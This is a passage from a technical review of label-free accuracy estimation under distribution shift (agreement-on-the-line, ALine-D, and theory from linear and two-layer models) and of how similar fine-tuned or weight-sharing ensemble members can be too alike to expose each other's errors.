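| RxRx1 (images of cells) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

ALine-D is the best or close to the best method throughout. Baek and colleagues put its error at 2 points or less wherever agreement is on the line, which is a little low, since the error is above 2 points on both CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2. The four-point error on CIFAR-10.2 is expected from the gap between the agreement and accuracy lines. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 87.6%, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. ALine-D is only slightly better than ATC on most of the CIFAR-10 shifts, and ATC is better on ImageNetV2. ALine-D's clearest advantage over ATC is on networks that do badly after the shift, whose accuracy ATC tends to misjudge.

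On Camelyon17, ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, less than any other method's but still too much for most uses. It is puzzling that it did better than the others on a shift where neither line fits, and Baek and colleagues leave the reason open. On iWildCam, it did slightly worse than the simplest method, which takes a network's average confidence as its accuracy and was off by 4.46 points.

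A team with only one trained network can still use the method by substituting snapshots saved during training for separate networks. Baek and colleagues tried this with one network on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, and the estimates were off by 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

The method's more unusual feature is a built-in warning, which the rival methods lack. An operator can see without labels whether the agreements lie on a line, and in these experiments, when they did not, the accuracies did not either. But the warning relies on an observed regularity, and a pure concept shift would not trigger it because such a shift leaves disagreement unchanged. The agreements would fall exactly on the diagonal, and the method would estimate no loss of accuracy, however large the actual loss was.

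### A line fitted over many pairs and the behaviour of one

A redundant system usually contains one particular pair or trio of networks, and a line fitted over many pairs does not guarantee where that pair or trio will fall. R² measures the scatter around the line relative to the spread of the whole collection, so a collection that ranges from poor networks to excellent ones can have an R² close to 1 and still have noticeable scatter.

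For the snow shift, the agreement line has an R² of 0.974. If the OOD agreements of the pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale (an assumption for illustration), the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.974) = 0.08, which is about 2 points near an agreement of 84%. A pair with an expected disagreement of 16% would then often have a disagreement of 14% or 18%, and its floor on coverage would be 42% or 54% instead of 48%. For fog, the same assumption gives a scatter of about 0.6 points.

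Ensemble designers also do not pick their networks at random. Baek and colleagues' points are randomly drawn pairs from a collection of networks that nobody trained to differ, but a designer who searches for the pair that disagrees most usefully on ID images has selected an outlier. The line predicts what that pair would do if it followed the same trend as the others.

### When better models do worse after the shift

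These results depend on the accuracy line, the linear relation between models' ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which this line slopes downwards, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. They first trained small networks to say whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five, with the colour partly giving away the answer. They flipped some of the training labels at random and trained the networks until they fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. The OOD test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the relation reversed when many were.

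They repeated this with over 400 networks on a version of the fMoW satellite image dataset in which the region of the world partly predicts the label. Networks that fitted the training data perfectly lay on a downward line when each label was corrupted with probability one half, and on an upward line when the labels were clean. Networks that did not fully fit the noisy labels also showed an upward trend, though a looser one. In these experiments, the trend reversed only with both the misleading regional cue and memorised label errors.

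Sanyal and colleagues trace the effect to irrelevant features. To memorise a wrong label, a model must put weight on irrelevant details that distinguish the image from its correctly labelled neighbours. Those details do little harm on ID data, but a shift that changes many of them at once moves the model's output far toward the wrong answer. In a simulation with linear classifiers, more training data made this worse, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels a larger dataset contains more of them to memorise. OOD accuracy fell while ID accuracy kept rising.

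A noise rate of one half is extreme, and the trend on the digits reversed only with a fair amount of noise. But labels collected automatically from the web contain errors, and modern networks are often large enough to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether agreement would also turn downwards. The failures in Baek and colleagues' table, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, scatter widely around an upward trend, so we can't infer from them how agreement would behave under a shift that puts accuracy on a tight line with a negative slope.

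### Do these benchmarks test the right shifts?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that benchmarks showing the accuracy line do not test robustness to spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data and stop doing so elsewhere. The paper derives conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on such cues, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the widely used benchmarks audited in the paper still show the line.

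*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a network trained on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the network learned to treat the tube as a sign of the disease. If images from a second hospital also show treated patients, the shortcut still works, so the network scores well at both hospitals and the accuracies line up. If they show untreated patients, the network misses the disease.

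The second hospital is the case that matters for redundant networks. Two networks trained on the same X-rays can both learn to look for the tube and then both call the untreated patients healthy. If the argument about benchmarks is right, the reassuring coverage figures for fog and new photographs come from shifts that leave shared shortcuts mostly intact, so they are weak evidence about shifts that break those shortcuts.

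The same lead author later found harmful shifts within the benchmarks themselves. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark and searched the OOD examples for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy. They chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. For chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (about three-quarters). The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained about 47% of a set of online comments, 30% of one collection of everyday photographs and 6% of PACS.

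A search over tens of thousands of images might find such a subset by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets made of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the search was finding something other than hard or mislabelled images. In a set of wildlife photographs, the excluded images looked like the training data, with animals centred and in daylight, while the selected ones showed animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The search needs correct labels, so an operator can't tell from unlabelled images whether a deployment falls inside such a subset.

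Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further. The models showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may be out-of-distribution for such a model, or the model may have seen both in training.

When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the X-ray subset using some architectures and tested it on entirely different ones, the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. Different architectures seem to share some shortcuts but not others, which matters when choosing a second channel.

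## Why agreement can follow accuracy: a model with linear classifiers

In 2022, Baek and colleagues found agreement-on-the-line only in neural networks and had no theory to explain it. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) showed that linear classifiers can produce it too, in a setting simple enough to calculate both accuracy and agreement. In that setting, whether the accuracy and agreement lines match depends mainly on how similar the classifiers are.

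### Two classes and a change of scale

The setting comes from Miller and colleagues. Each input x is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of class +1 are normally distributed around a centre μ and those of class −1 around −μ, both with covariance σ²Σ. The matrix Σ gives the shape of the scatter (how much the inputs vary in each direction) and σ gives its size.

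A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total is positive. If w is the list of weights, the total for an input of class +1 is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ√(wᵀΣw). The classifier is right when the total is above zero, so

accuracy = Φ(z), where z = w·μ / (σ√(wᵀΣw))

and z is the classifier's accuracy on the probit scale.

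A scale shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ and changes nothing else, so it multiplies z by m = α/γ for any weights. The accuracies of all linear classifiers then lie exactly on a line through zero with slope m. For example, m could be 0.6 because the class centres move 40% closer together or because the scatter grows by two-thirds.

Miller and colleagues showed that the line still holds approximately if the centres also move in a new random direction chosen independently of the classifiers. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given classifier's weight vector, so deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

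### The similarity score

Agreement depends on one more number. Divide each classifier's total by its standard deviation. For an input of class +1, the result is z plus a random part with standard deviation 1. Both classifiers see the same input, so their random parts are correlated, and the correlation is the similarity score:

ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Two classifiers with ρ = 1 respond identically to every input, and two with ρ = 0 make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

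agreement = Φ₂(z₁, z₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−z₁, −z₂; ρ)

Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that, of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the first falls below a and the second falls below b. The second term is the rate of shared errors, S.

A scale shift multiplies z₁ and z₂ by m but does not change ρ, because Σ stays the same. Agreement follows the accuracy line if its probit is also multiplied by m. No simple formula gives the probit of agreement, so Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter calculated it numerically. They counted a pair as on the line if it was within 0.05 of it on the probit scale.

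### A worked case

Suppose both classifiers have z = 1.5, or 93.3% accuracy, and the shift has m = 0.6. Then z falls to 0.9 and accuracy to 81.6% for any ρ. The table shows what the agreement formula implies for five values of ρ. The fourth column gives the agreement that would put the pair on the accuracy line.

| ρ | Agreement, ID | Agreement after the shift | Agreement on the line | Coverage, ID | Coverage after the shift |
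|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 70.0% | 75.5% | 93% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 87% | 73% |
| 0.46 | 90.0% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 93.6% | 86.5% | 82.0% | 48% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Agreement follows the accuracy line when ρ is about 0.46. More similar classifiers disagree too little after the shift, so the line overestimates their accuracy. With ρ = 1 they never disagree, and an operator who fitted the line to such a pair would estimate that accuracy was still 93.3%, although each classifier's error rate has almost tripled. A pair with ρ = 0.8 would give an estimate of 86.2%. Very dissimilar classifiers disagree more than the line predicts, and a pair with ρ = 0 would give an estimate of 75.2%, which is too low.

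The best pair for estimating accuracy is therefore not the best pair for catching errors. Independent classifiers don't follow the line, but each exposes 82% of the other's errors after the shift. In the pair that follows the line, each exposes only 60%, down from 75% before the shift. In this model, a designer of redundant channels wants the lowest ρ available, even if that makes the accuracy estimates worse.

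The model also reproduces the PACS pattern, in which disagreement roughly matched error on familiar images but was lower than error on new styles. The two classifiers' disagreement equals their error on ID data if ρ is about 0.78. After the shift, they disagree on 14.1% of inputs, while each is wrong on 18.4%.

### Larger shifts need more different classifiers

In an extreme shift, m approaches zero and the inputs carry almost no information about the class, so every classifier's accuracy approaches 50%. Agreement must also approach 50% to stay on the line, but the formula for agreement approaches ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 65% for ρ = 0.46. Only ρ = 0 gives 50%, because similar classifiers still tend to give the same answers when their accuracy is no better than chance. When m = 1 there is no shift, so agreement stays on the line for any value of ρ.

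For shifts in between, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter fitted a formula to their numerical results. They report that a pair stays within 0.05 of the line if ρ lies in the range

0.3·z₁z₂(√m − 0.2) ± [0.1m − 0.1m²(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + 0.5m³]

for z₁ and z₂ between 0 and 2 and m between 0.2 and 0.9. The first part is the centre of the range, which moves towards zero as m falls. The part in square brackets is half the width, and its m³ term makes it shrink quickly. For the worked pair, the centre is 0.39 and the half-width 0.16, so ρ may lie between about 0.23 and 0.55.

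The formula is only a rough fit. At ρ = 0.23, the worked pair is off the line by about 0.09, not 0.05. Calculating agreement directly gives a range of 0.34 to 0.57, which is consistent with a closer approximation in the paper's appendix that centres the range on 0.45. The next table compares the fitted formula with the direct calculation for other shifts, again with two classifiers that start at 93.3%.

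| m | Accuracy after the shift | Range of ρ, fitted formula | Range of ρ, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.1% | 0.07 to 0.94 | about 0 to 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 88.5% | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 81.6% | 0.23 to 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 72.6% | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 61.8% | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.16 to 0.29 |

The ranges in both columns narrow sharply as the shift grows. Almost any pair stays close to the line under a mild shift, so good agreement lines on mild benchmarks are weak evidence that the same networks would stay on the line under a severe shift.

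### Why trained classifiers can land in the range

Nothing so far explains why real classifiers should have a suitable ρ. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter imitate training by mixing the best possible classifier, w*, with a random direction ε perpendicular to it:

w = a·w* + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

A small a stands for little training, and a = 1 for training that reaches the optimum. If the inputs scatter equally in all directions, a classifier's z is a times z*, the probit accuracy of w*. The average similarity score of two such classifiers is

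a₁a₂ = z₁z₂ / z*²

Like the centre of the fitted range, this average is proportional to z₁z₂. They are equal if z* = 1.82/√(√m − 0.2), so the best classifier is 98.2% accurate for m = 0.9, 99.2% for m = 0.6 and 99.99% for m = 0.2. When the task is almost perfectly solvable, a classifier needs only a little of w* to reach 93.3%, and the rest of its weights stay random and different from the other classifier's. When the researchers trained logistic classifiers by gradient descent from random starting weights, the similarity scores had much the same distribution as in the mixtures.

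The model also shows how agreement could fail to follow accuracy for linear classifiers. Two classifiers that both reach the optimum are identical, so ρ = 1 and their agreement stays at 100%. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so long training brings every starting point towards the same weights. This may partly explain why the linear models in the 2022 experiments were off the line, though Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter do not test it. For a similar reason, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* that lightly fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network would not differ enough after a shift.

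### Data that vary in only a few directions

With many dimensions, individual pairs of classifiers usually have similarity scores close to the average, so when the average is in the right range, most pairs are in or near it. Two random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the random parts of two classifiers barely overlap. If both classifiers in a pair are 93.3% accurate and the best classifier is 97.7% accurate, the paper's bound puts at least 95% of pairs within about 0.05 of the average score of 0.56.

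This changes when the inputs vary mostly in a few directions. The eigenvalues of Σ measure the variance along the main directions of the data. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k², as in one of the paper's simulations, the first ten of 500 directions hold 94% of the variance. The similarity score weights each direction by its variance, so a few directions largely determine it. Chance can then make one pair of classifiers very similar and another very dissimilar, so agreement scatters widely, although every accuracy still lies exactly on its line.

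Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter looked for this effect in real images. They took image features from a version of CLIP (a network pretrained on images with captions), trained linear classifiers on these features for CIFAR-10, and tested them on all 19 artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10C. On most corruptions, agreement fitted its line about as well as accuracy did. On six it fitted worse:

| Corruption | R² of accuracy | R² of agreement |
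|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |

For fog, contrast and motion blur, both values were 0.99. The eigenvalues fell off faster on the corruptions where agreement fitted worse, as the model predicts. But these results don't isolate the cause, because the worst fits also came from the largest shifts, which the model predicts will be difficult for a different reason, and all the features came from one pretrained network.

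### False positives

The failures in the table are false alarms, in which agreement scatters even though accuracy is fairly predictable. The opposite failure, in which agreement falls on a clear line but accuracy is unpredictable, would mislead an operator more seriously.

The paper proves a partial safeguard. When the shift is more than a change of scale, some classifiers miss the accuracy line. Call the worst miss δ, on the probit scale, and let z_bad be the ID probit accuracy of that classifier. The proof compares it with w* and assumes that it does worse after the shift than the line predicts. Its miss must then push the agreement of some pair off the line by at least

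[2Φ(m√(z*² − z_bad²)) − 1] · |δ|

If the best classifier has 97.7% accuracy (z* = 2), a bad one has 84.1% (z_bad = 1) and m = 0.6, the factor in square brackets is 0.70, so at least 70% of the miss carries over to agreement. For m = 0.2, the lower bound is only 27%. The bound is tightest when the best classifier is nearly perfect, because a classifier's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its own accuracy.

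Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter conclude that agreement cannot follow the line when accuracy does not, but their theorem proves less than that. They split the deviation of agreement into three parts, caused by the change of scale, by classifiers missing the accuracy line, and by a change in ρ. The theorem bounds only the second part, which the other two could cancel. It also measures agreement against the accuracy line, which an operator can't locate without labels. The operator can check only whether the agreements form a straight line, and that line could differ from the accuracy line.

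### A two-layer model with a different intercept

An earlier paper, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023), shows how this can happen in two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. The networks predict a number instead of a class, so error is the average squared difference from the right answer, and disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' predictions. The inputs are normally distributed, and the shift changes their covariance.

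Lee and colleagues calculated both quantities as the numbers of inputs, training examples and hidden units grow without limit. They varied the width of the hidden layer to get a series of networks. When there are more hidden units than training examples and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), disagreement before and after the shift lies exactly on a line. This line has the same slope as the line for error, but its intercept can differ. If it does, using the disagreement line to estimate error gives a result that is wrong by the same amount for every network.

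This kind of mismatch can occur when two networks are trained on the same data. As the hidden layers get wider, the random first layer matters less and the training data determine the predictions. Disagreement falls to zero, but both networks still share any error that comes from the data.

There is no line if the two networks have the same first layer but different training data, or if they have fewer hidden units than training examples. Regularisation makes the line approximate.

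Lee and colleagues tested the theory on two-class versions of three image datasets, with 1,000 training examples and 3,000 to 49,000 hidden units. Disagreement followed a line on all three. Error did not follow a clear line, especially on a reduced version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions and on the Camelyon17 tissue images. Lee and colleagues attribute this to concept shift, which does not affect disagreement. These results are false positives of the kind that Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter hoped to exclude, though their theorem does not cover this regression setting.

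### Shifts that change more than the scale

The Gaussian model has two equally common classes, so it leaves out label shift and differences among wrong answers. Its accuracy lines must pass through 50% on both axes, but most lines measured on image benchmarks have a clearly negative bias. The model's strongest assumption is that the shift changes only the scale.

Gaussian noise on images breaks that assumption because it adds the same variance in every direction. A classifier that relies on directions in which the original images vary little loses more accuracy than one that relies on directions in which they vary a lot. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared the features that networks compute just before their final layer for clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. The cosine similarity between clean and noisy images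 was 0.69 for the class centres and 0.75 for the covariances, whereas a pure change of scale would give 1 for both.

They then applied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to unlabelled new inputs while it is in use. One simple method recomputes the averages and variances used to normalise the network's internal signals. With this method, the two similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and the Gaussian model predicted a slope of 0.751 from the features, close to the measured 0.758. On Camelyon17, another adaptation method raised the R² of agreement from 0.15 to 0.97 and that of accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. These results support the Gaussian model as an account of when accuracy follows a line. The evidence for agreement is less direct, because Kim, Sun and colleagues did not measure similarity scores between networks.

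Unlike a pure scale shift, a change in the shape of the scatter can also change ρ. Suppose the worked pair starts with ρ = 0.46 and the shift raises it to 0.8 while accuracy again falls to 81.6%. Disagreement rises from 10.0% to 13.5%, rather than to the 22.2% it would reach if ρ stayed at 0.46, and coverage drops from 75% to 37%. The paper isolates this effect but does not bound its size.

Miller and colleagues' result also doesn't cover shared shortcuts, because it allows the class centres to move in a new direction only if that direction is unrelated to the classifiers. If two classifiers both detect collapsed lungs by the chest tube used to treat them, testing on untreated patients at another hospital moves the centres in the direction that both classifiers depend on. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can be highly non-linear when an adversary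 who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A shift that removes a shared shortcut could have a similar effect without an adversary.

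## Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model

A team that needs several channels can fine-tune a foundation model instead of training each channel from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that its developer has already trained on broad data, and fine-tuning continues that training briefly on examples of the team's own task. Repeating the fine-tuning with a small change each time produces several models with little additional computation.

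These copies may be too similar for their agreement to indicate their accuracy. They start from identical weights and move only a short distance from them, and in the Gaussian model of the previous section, agreement follows accuracy under a severe shift only if the classifiers are different enough. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Saxena and colleagues, tests which small changes produce enough difference.

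### Three sources of difference, one at a time

The experiments used two kinds of fine-tuning. In linear probing, the pretrained network stays frozen and training adjusts only a new final layer, the head, which turns the network's features into an answer. In full fine-tuning, training adjusts every weight in small steps. Saxena and colleagues built each ensemble from a single base model and varied one thing between the copies:

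- random heads: each copy starts with different random weights in its head;
- data order: each copy sees the same training examples in a different order;
- data subsets: each copy trains on its own random 10% of the examples (30% and 50% in further tests).

They also trained the copies for different lengths of time. This spread out the copies' ID accuracies, which is necessary for fitting a line.

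The base model for images was a version of CLIP. The base models for language were GPT-2 Medium, OPT-125M and BERT, all small by current standards. One language task was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by marking a passage in a Wikipedia text. The shifted texts for this task included Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. Accuracy was the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and agreement was the same overlap between two models' answers. In the other language task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies were fine-tuned for this on a dataset called MNLI and then tested on another called SNLI.

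### An agreement line close to the diagonal

For linear probes on CLIP, OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy followed a line on most image shifts, and so did OOD agreement against ID agreement, whatever made the copies differ. The two lines matched only when the copies differed in their random heads. When they differed in data order or data subsets, they agreed almost as often on the shifted images as on ordinary ones, although their accuracy had fallen.

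Saxena and colleagues measured the consequences with the ALine estimators, which use the agreement line to predict a model's OOD accuracy. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true accuracy, so an estimate of 90% for a model that is 66% accurate counts as an error of 36%.

| Base model | Weights trained | Shift | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
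| CLIP | Head | CIFAR-10C | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| CLIP | All | CIFAR-10C | 29.4% | 70.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | All | SQuAD to Amazon | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | All | SQuAD to Reddit | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| OPT-125M | All | SQuAD to Amazon | 6.5% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| BERT | All | SQuAD to Amazon | 14.7% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| OPT-125M | All | MNLI to SNLI | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
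| OPT-125M | Head | MNLI to SNLI | 5.4% | 12.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Head | MNLI to SNLI | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Random heads gave the smallest error in every row but the last. Their advantage was large for linear probes on CLIP, modest for most of the language models, and only four points over data subsets when training adjusted all of CLIP's weights. In that case random heads still had an error of 29%, too large for the estimate to be much use.

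The gap was wider on Office-Home, which has images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). Random heads gave errors of 10% to 14%, depending on the training style, compared with 21% to 110% for data order and at least 78% for data subsets.

The 14.6% error in the first row is an average over all 19 CIFAR-10C corruptions, and most of it comes from four of them. The error was between 37% and 66% on Gaussian, shot and speckle noise and on glass blur, and averaged 5.4% on the other 15. The confidence-based method ATC had smaller errors than ALine-D on the four high-error corruptions.

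### Why the operator gets no warning

An operator can detect a poor fit from the R² of the agreement line. On the four difficult corruptions, R² was 0.85 to 0.90, and Saxena and colleagues treat anything at or below 0.95 as unreliable. This test does not catch copies that are too similar. For pixelated images, Saxena and colleagues repeated the linear probing with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size. R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three sources of difference, but the line for copies that differed only in data order had the wrong slope.

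An operator can't detect the problem from the slope either, because a harmless shift also produces a line near the diagonal. On a second MNLI test set, drawn from other kinds of text, the models lost hardly any accuracy and their agreement hardly changed. Without labels, the operator can't tell this case from a harmful shift that hardly changes agreement because the copies are so similar.

Disagreement exposes far fewer errors if it doesn't grow as accuracy falls. Suppose two copies are each 95% accurate on ID data and agree on 95% of it, and a shift then lowers each one's accuracy to 80%. If agreement follows the accuracy line, the copies disagree on 20% of the shifted inputs, which exposes at least half of each copy's errors. If agreement stays on the diagonal, they disagree on only 5%, which exposes between 12.5% and 25% of each copy's errors. They then give the same wrong answer on at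 least 15% of inputs, and the accuracy estimated from their agreement is still 95%.

### Why the copies fall back on shared behaviour

Saxena and colleagues suggest that lightly fine-tuned models may "revert back" to what the base model does when an input is unlike the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning corrects the model on the task's own examples, where the copies can also come to differ slightly. On other inputs, most of the model's behaviour still comes from pretraining, which the copies share. The paper presents this as an intuition, without supporting theory.

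A linear probe shows one way it could happen. Each training step adds multiples of the training images' features to the head's weights, so the weight on a feature that is near zero in all of those images barely changes. Suppose there are two features, the second is near zero throughout the training data, and copies A and B both start with a weight of 0.5 on it. Training on the data in different orders leaves A with weights of 2.0 and 0.5 and B with weights of 2.1 and 0.5.

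Suppose a shifted image has features 0.3 and −2, and the correct total is positive. Copy A's total is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and copy B's is 0.63 − 1.0 = −0.37, so both are wrong and they agree. If B's second weight had started at −0.5, its total would be 0.63 + 1.0 = 1.63, and the copies would disagree. Random starting values for the second weight have almost no effect on ID images, where the second feature is near zero, but they determine the answer on the shifted image. Data order and data subsets affect only how training changes the weights, and training barely changes the second weight.

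By this reasoning, long training would erase the advantage of random heads, just as it makes the logistic classifiers in the previous section alike. Saxena and colleagues saw no sign of this on pixelated images, where the two lines matched with random heads over a thousandfold range of learning rates. They also found that the lines matched for probes trained on only ten images per class.

This ranking of the three sources is the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch and tested on ID images, where different training data produced more disagreement than different starting weights. Saxena and colleagues note that they instead measured how agreement changes from ID to OOD data, and that they trained their models only lightly. A designer who chose a source of diversity by its effect on ID disagreement could therefore choose the wrong one.

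### Training further from the starting point

To check that light training was responsible, Saxena and colleagues also trained 18-layer networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes through the data. On images with artificial snow, the only corruption they tested, the agreement line matched the accuracy line with any of the three sources of difference. The lines matched even when the networks started from the same weights, presumably because long training moved them far from those weights.

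Full fine-tuning falls between linear probing and training from scratch. The choice of source mattered less for the language models than for linear probes on CLIP, and the paper argues that its effect shrinks as the copies' weights move apart.

The models also behaved differently when they wrote out their answers to the SQuAD questions instead of marking a passage. GPT-2 has no separate head for this task, so Saxena and colleagues gave the copies different random weights in small added modules. All three sources worked about equally well, with errors of 5% to 14% for random weights, 5% to 12% for data order and 7% to 16% for data subsets. Saxena and colleagues explain that a model has more room to differ when it chooses every word from its whole vocabulary. The copies may also have moved further from the base model, since the learning rate was 500 times higher than in the version with marked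 passages. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because different weights were being trained.

Giving each copy a randomly initialized final layer does not guarantee that the copies will disagree under shift. Jiang and colleagues' pretrained PACS networks also started with different final layers, yet when one network trained on photos misclassified a cartoon, another usually gave the same wrong label.

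Benchmark scores also seem to carry over from a base model to its descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted the scores of language models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B by fine-tuning or by merging the weights of several models. On difficult benchmarks, the scores of a model's direct ancestors reliably predicted its own, apparently because neither process changed performance much. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, since two models with equal scores can fail on different questions.

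### Copies of different base models

A designer can also fine-tune several base models instead of one. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, the largest with 7 billion parameters and none newer than 2023. Each had been pretrained on its own mixture of text. After fine-tuning, their accuracies fell on one line, and agreement between pairs of models, including pairs with different bases, followed nearly the same line.

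ALine-D's error was 1.6% to 6.3% on the four SQuAD shifts, while ATC's was 19% on Reddit posts and 24% on Amazon reviews. ALine-D's error was lower than with the single-base ensembles in the table above on SNLI (2.9%, down from 11.7%) and Amazon reviews (3.6%, down from 6.3%), but about the same on Reddit posts. The two sets of ensembles differ in more than the number of bases, so mixing bases may not account for all of the gain.

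Three of the eleven models share one pretraining run, because Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of Llama. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models fall on a single accuracy line because their pretraining texts were so similar. They cite earlier research in which image models pretrained on different datasets followed different accuracy lines, so a collection of image models with different pretrained bases might not fall on a single line.

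Fine-tuning itself contributes to the fit. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B, saved during pretraining and tested on the SQuAD questions without fine-tuning, gave only a loose fit for both accuracy (R² of 0.91) and agreement (0.89). The paper concludes that agreement can't reliably predict their performance.

### Members that share most of their weights

Some methods save more memory by having the members share weights permanently. BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix W for each layer and gives every member two short lists of numbers, r and s. A member's matrix is W with row i multiplied by rᵢ and column j by sⱼ. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240, barely more than a single network. Sharing W restricts how the members can differ. Dividing one member's weights by another's, entry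 by entry, always gives a matrix whose rows are multiples of each other, which would almost never happen with two separately trained networks.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary images, on CIFAR-10C at its highest severity, and on SVHN's house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement between members with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities spread apart.

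For an ensemble of separately trained networks, the divergence rose from 0.037 on ordinary images to 0.176 on corrupted ones and 0.277 on house numbers. For BatchEnsemble, it rose from 0.002 to 0.008 and 0.010, a roughly similar factor on the corrupted images but from a much lower starting value. BatchEnsemble's accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 54.7%, about the same as a single network's, so its members made mostly the same mistakes.

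Zamyatin and colleagues then counted disagreements directly in four-member ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost never gave different answers, whether the test images were in-distribution, shifted or of another kind. Separately trained networks disagreed substantially on the same images.

None of these networks was pretrained, so the result shows that sharing weights during training can remove disagreement by itself. The original BatchEnsemble experiments got better results with wider, deeper networks and three to five times as much training. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that gain to the larger networks, but they have not measured disagreement at that scale.

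In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the pretrained weight matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it. An ensemble then needs one copy of the base model plus a small adapter, made up of these thin matrices, for each member. *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) built such ensembles to label every pixel in images of crops, saving the adapters at several points in a single training run. For one model, each adapter took up 5.5 megabytes, compared with 432 megabytes for a full copy.

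One study compared two versions of an ensemble on photographs of cauliflower fields, under 80 combinations of artificial shift. In the plain version, the members differed only in when during the training run they were saved. In the other, each member also trained on randomly rotated or flipped images. This augmentation made the adapters more accurate and better calibrated on the shifted images. It also improved the calibration of full copies, but reduced their accuracy somewhat.

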